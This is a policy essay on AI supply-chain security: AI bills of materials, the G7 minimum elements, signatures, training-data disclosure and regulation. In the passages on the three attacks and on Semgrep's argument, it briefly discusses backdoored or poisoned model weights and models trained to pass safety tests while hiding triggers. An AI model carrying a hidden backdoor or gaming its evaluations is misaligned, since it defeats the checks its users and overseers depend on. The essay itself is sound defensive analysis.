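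Coding assistants and concentrated keys make compromised software a bigger and faster-moving problem, but the old defences still work against it. Although altered weights need new defences, the known thefts of 2026 came through ordinary code and stolen credentials, so "old problem, new targets" is the better description.

Hughes mostly seems to agree. In issue 90 he presented the TeamPCP campaign as a risk he had "been writing about for years", and went back to *Software Transparency* to explain it. In his later essay he lists plug-ins and add-on skills for AI agents alongside code libraries as layers of the same supply chain. He went further in August 2026 in *It Was Never the Model*, a Resilient Cyber essay on the OWASP list. In the subtitle he tells practitioners to focus on the "harness", the software that surrounds a model and connects it to tools and data.

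That advice is hard to reconcile with his judgement in March that attacks on the model supply chain were "equally consequential". They conflict less if he meant the March remark partly as a forecast, and he did write that the model supply chain "is becoming" as critical to secure.

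## AI bills of materials, attestation and disclosure by model providers

If models need to be secured as carefully as software, a company has to know which models it runs and what went into them. An AI bill of materials (AIBOM) extends a software bill of materials (SBOM) to cover models, datasets and their origins. Hughes has backed the idea since at least 2024, but his case for it is scattered across short remarks.

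### What Hughes wants to know about a model

In issue 96 of Resilient Cyber, Hughes discussed Cisco's tool for tracing a model's ancestry and said a company should be able to find out whether a model it uses has inherited security flaws from an earlier one, comes with licence conditions, or was redistributed without permission. Ancestry records are more useful for the two legal questions than for the security one, because licences are usually public, whereas flaws may be hidden.

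In his Resilient Cyber essay on the March attacks, Hughes urged companies to take open-source code "from verified sources with full provenance" instead of whatever an AI agent recommends. In issue 97 of Resilient Cyber, he extended this concern to skills, the add-ons that give agents new abilities, writing that most organisations have "zero visibility" into the skills their agents use.

Hughes's view of openness by model providers is less clear. In issue 98, he agreed with British government guidance against hiding public code for fear of AI-assisted hackers. He wrote that openness with "operational maturity" is better than secrecy with a backlog of unfixed flaws, but he meant source code, not training data. In his July 2026 essay in Resilient Cyber, he wrote that a Chinese open-weight model appeals to buyers because it is cheap, they can run it on their own machines, and no government can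 order it switched off. Buyers can get these benefits without knowing anything about the training data.

Helen Oakley, who ran software supply-chain security at SAP and co-led a working group on AIBOMs under CISA, made a fuller case for them on Hughes's podcast in September 2024. According to the summary in Resilient Cyber's *S6E32*, she wanted AIBOMs to cover datasets, training and even energy consumption. She also said that companies must monitor AI models in real time because the models keep changing while they run. This claim fits hosted models, which their providers update, better than downloaded ones. Another guest, Daniel Bardenstein, is from Manifest Cyber, which works in the AIBOM market.

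### What an AIBOM contains

The G7 Cybersecurity Working Group, which brings together CISA and its counterparts in the other G7 countries, published a list of minimum elements for AIBOMs on 12 May 2026. The group calls an AIBOM an "SBOM for AI". The list has 50 elements in seven clusters and supplements the ordinary SBOM. The minimum elements are voluntary.

Suppose the furniture retailer writes an AIBOM for its chatbot, which runs a refined version of a Llama model from a stranger's Hugging Face account and passes difficult questions to a larger hosted model. It might look like this:

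| Cluster | What it covers | Entry for the chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Metadata | Who wrote the AIBOM, when and with what tool; their signature | Retailer's security team, 3 June, after the build; signed |
| System-level properties | The system's parts and purpose, and how data moves through it | Customer service; model, LiteLLM, delivery database; difficult questions go to an outside provider |
| Models | Name, maker, version, hash, ancestry, training method, licence | Refined model: uploader's account, hash, derived from Llama. Hosted model: name and maker; hash unknown |
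| Dataset properties | Contents, origin, sensitivity, hash, licence | Refinement: customer-service chats, according to the uploader. Original training: unknown |
| Infrastructure | Software needed to run the system; link to any hardware list | Python, Transformers, server software; no hardware list |
| Security properties | Protective measures, certifications, where to look up known flaws | Filter on questions and answers; no certification |
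| Key performance indicators | Security test results; operating figures such as uptime | Uptime 99.9%; no test for hidden triggers |

The retailer cannot calculate a hash for the hosted model because it never holds the file. The working group tells authors to write "unknown" in such cases. The retailer also has only the uploader's claims to rely on for information about the refinement data.

The working group considered an element for how far a system acts on its own, but left it out, noting that countries may handle this differently. For someone with Hughes's worries about agents, this is a large omission. A reader of the AIBOM would have to work out from the data flows whether the chatbot can issue refunds without approval. The list also omits energy consumption, which Oakley wanted.

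*Driving AI Transparency* (Friedman and Leiserson, 2026), a memo for the Institute for Security and Technology (IST), a US think tank, objects that a voluntary list can't serve as a minimum. Allan Friedman, who led the US government's work on SBOMs for years, and Nick Leiserson also find some elements, such as "security controls", too open-ended. Two suppliers could both fill in that element honestly and produce text that no program could compare. The memo suggests starting with 21 fields about models and datasets, on top of a full SBOM.

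Hughes does not seem to have treated the G7 list as major news. Issue 97, published three days after the list, does not mention it, and neither do issues 98 and 100.

### What a signature proves

To sign a file, its author calculates a hash of the contents and combines it with a private key to produce a signature. Anyone with the matching public key can check the signature against the file. The check fails if even one character has changed. A valid signature therefore shows that the holder of the private key signed exactly this file.

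An attestation is a signed statement about how someone made or checked a component, such as "we trained this model on these datasets". The signature proves who made the statement, but not that it is true. The signer may not be the model's maker, since the G7 list allows one organisation to write an AIBOM for another's product.

TechWorks' *SBOM and TAIBOM* describes a British scheme that applies this to a whole AI system. Developers sign the training data, weights and code separately, then sign the links between them. The retailer could use these records to find which of its models depend on a certain dataset and trace that answer back to named signers.

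Signatures would help most if someone broke into Hugging Face and replaced a popular model. If the publisher had signed the original weights with a key kept elsewhere, the intruder could not produce a valid signature for the replacement, and anyone who checked the signature would notice the change.

Provenance records help much less when attackers control the system that publishes or signs packages. In May, TeamPCP attacked TanStack, a set of JavaScript packages, and took publishing tokens from the memory of the project's build system. Hughes reported in issue 100 of Resilient Cyber that attackers had also distributed malware "with valid provenance across 32 Red Hat packages". They had abused trusted publishing, in which a download site accepts releases directly from a project's build system. A malicious package can therefore have an accurate record showing that it came through the official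 channel.

### Testing the AIBOM against three attacks

An AIBOM could help the retailer avoid a bad component or quickly find out that it already has one. The AIBOM is much more likely to help with some of the three kinds of attack described so far than with others.

An AI bill of materials (AIBOM) probably would not have stopped the fake OpenAI model. A developer would have run the attackers' script before anyone listed the model, and attackers who copied OpenAI's description could have copied an AIBOM too. A signature would have protected the retailer only if OpenAI had signed the whole repository, including the scripts, and the retailer's computers had refused to run unsigned downloads. After the attack, the AIBOM would have been useful only if it covered experiments on developers' laptops.

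The AIBOM would not have blocked the malicious LiteLLM releases either, but in this case it would have done what Hughes wants from an inventory. The retailer could have used it to find the affected application, though an ordinary SBOM would have been just as fast. The AIBOM also lists the outside services each system uses, so the retailer would have known which AI providers' keys to replace.

The AIBOM would list poisoned weights the same way it lists clean ones. The hash would match and any signature would be valid, because the maker would have signed the poisoned version. But if researchers later found a backdoor in the original Llama model, the recorded ancestry would let the retailer take the chatbot offline that day, without Cisco's tool.

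This works less well if the poison came from a few hundred web pages. The retailer might find "web crawl" listed as the data's origin, but that is true of almost every large language model. The retailer would need the model's maker to say whether those pages were in the training text.

### Training data that nobody discloses

Model makers often won't answer questions about their training data. Friedman and Leiserson acknowledge that many of the largest commercial developers treat it as a trade secret, so the information is missing for the most widely used models. Some makers also don't know the full answer. They may have bought a dataset that someone else had already filtered, or assembled one from so many countries that "country of origin" means little.

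Friedman and Leiserson would keep the fields anyway and have suppliers record each gap as a "known unknown". They hope that visible gaps and customer pressure will gradually make disclosure normal. A recorded gap has some immediate use, since the retailer could refuse to let a model of unknown origin handle payments. But it is little help in choosing a supplier if every leading supplier leaves the same field blank.

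They also suggest that buyers ask for less than full disclosure. A European company worried about privacy law could request an attestation or an outside assessment that the data met certain conditions, without seeing the data. A large AI company seems more likely to agree to that, although an attestation without an outside check still depends on the supplier's honesty.

### Why a correct list can mislead

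Even with a complete AIBOM, the retailer would not know how its chatbot will behave. Semgrep, which sells code-scanning tools, argues in *You Can't Reverse Engineer Your Way Out of the AI Supply Chain* (2026) that no method can reliably detect a backdoor in a model's weights. Good test scores don't rule out a backdoor, because developers can train a model to pass the tests.

Semgrep and Hughes both draw on a 1984 lecture by the computer scientist Ken Thompson. Thompson described a compiler (the tool that turns source code into a working program) that secretly put a backdoor into the programs it built and into later versions of itself. A programmer could therefore read all the source code and find nothing wrong. Semgrep worries that a model might likewise inherit a flaw from something in its ancestry.

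Friedman and Leiserson accept much of this. They write that an AIBOM shows what a system contains but cannot fully capture its behaviour at a given moment, especially when agents fetch data and tools as they run. Semgrep's argument is therefore a good reason not to treat an AIBOM as proof that a model is safe, but an AIBOM can still help find out who is affected once someone else has found a problem. The argument also strengthens the case for provenance, since a buyer who cannot inspect a model has little except its history to judge it by.

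Semgrep calls for independent auditors as well as provenance standards, because that history must come from a trustworthy source. It wants AI companies to let outsiders check the data, the filtering and the stages of training. Semgrep also notes that there is no public evidence of anyone deliberately poisoning a widely used open model.

Issue 96 of Resilient Cyber reported that Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI had agreed to let CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, examine models before release. CAISI had by then completed more than 40 evaluations. AI companies will evidently let outsiders examine their models on agreed terms, but CAISI mainly studies what models can do. An auditor checking provenance would need to see the training data, which the companies guard closely.

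### Getting suppliers to write them

SBOM adoption was slow at first. SC Media's *Challenges remain in SBOM adoption* reports that Friedman, then at CISA, attributed this to a lack of supply and a lack of demand, each causing the other. Dan Lorenc, the head of Chainguard, said that existing SBOMs were full of inconsistencies and missing data. Lorenc has a commercial interest in this criticism because Chainguard sells an alternative, but CISA also made improving SBOM quality a priority.

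Hughes's Resilient Cyber essay on the March attacks suggests that he has seen only limited progress. He wrote that, after "the better part of a decade" of talk about SBOMs and related tools, most organisations still did their compliance work by hand or with "stitched-together tooling". In issue 100, he welcomed a Pentagon plan to replace static security paperwork with live data. The Pentagon's security chief had complained that the paperwork was out of date within six months. An AIBOM filled in once a year would have the same weakness.

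To avoid repeating the slow start, Friedman and Leiserson want to address suppliers and buyers at the same time. Buyers would first require suppliers to keep an internal inventory good enough to answer questions when a new threat appears. Meanwhile, industry and government would agree on the contents of a standard AIBOM, which buyers could then require in contracts. Their draft legislation allows 540 days to settle the contents and another 180 to update the purchasing rules.

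Nearly two years is a long time in AI, but Leiserson told ReversingLabs that moving too early could leave every customer asking for something different. He asked policymakers not to demand AIBOMs tomorrow "because we don't know what that means". The two authors admit that if customers never see the inventory in the first stage, they must take the supplier's word that it exists and is adequate.

Companies can already write such demands into contracts. *AI Bills of Materials (AI-BOMs) and Model Provenance* (2026), by the law firm Foley & Lardner, presents AIBOMs to manufacturers as a way to trace a corrupted dataset or a vulnerable component. *US CISA, G7 Partners in Europe and Asia Release Minimum Elements* (2026), by the law firm Morgan Lewis, suggests that contracts for higher-risk uses require a new AIBOM when the model or its data changes. Friedman and Leiserson add that a supplier could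 be in breach of contract if its product doesn't match its AIBOM.

Our furniture retailer could ask the provider of its hosted model for such a clause, though a large provider might refuse a small customer. The retailer would have to write its own AIBOM for its main model, which came from a stranger.

### What the law requires

The EU's AI Act requires makers of high-risk systems to document their software, training methods, data origins and tests, though it does not require an AIBOM as such. Morgan Lewis notes that these requirements overlap with the G7 list. In May 2026, EU lawmakers agreed to postpone the high-risk rules from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into other products. Hughes called the delay a relief "but not an invitation to wait".

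A chatbot that answers delivery questions is unlikely to count as high-risk. Since August 2025, the Act has separately required makers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content. That summary is too general to show whether a model was trained on 250 particular web pages. From December 2027, another EU law, the Cyber Resilience Act, is due to require makers of most digital products to keep an SBOM.

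The strongest federal SBOM requirement in the United States covers medical devices. Since March 2023, makers of devices with cybersecurity risks have had to include an SBOM when they apply for approval, and the Food and Drug Administration may refuse an application if the SBOM is deficient. The requirement covers software components and does not mention training data. For connected vehicles, the Commerce Department proposed requiring companies to submit SBOMs, but dropped the proposal after they objected that the information was sensitive. Companies must now certify that they have checked their supply chains and keep evidence to provide if the department asks.

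Federal purchasing rules have become looser. In January 2026, the White House budget office withdrew its requirement for software suppliers to attest that they followed secure practices. Agencies may still ask for an SBOM, but they decide whether to do so based on risk. An editor at the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, called the change a step backwards. By contrast, Hughes's essay reports that FedRAMP is adding SBOMs to its requirements for cloud services.

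In July, CISA and other agencies published *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)*, which updated the general SBOM guidance from 2021. President Trump's executive order on AI of 2 June set deadlines for federal agencies but kept measures for private companies voluntary. In issue 100 of Resilient Cyber, Hughes objected that voluntary measures are too slow when attackers can exploit a new flaw within hours. He was arguing about how fast companies fix flaws and did not call for mandatory AI bills of materials.
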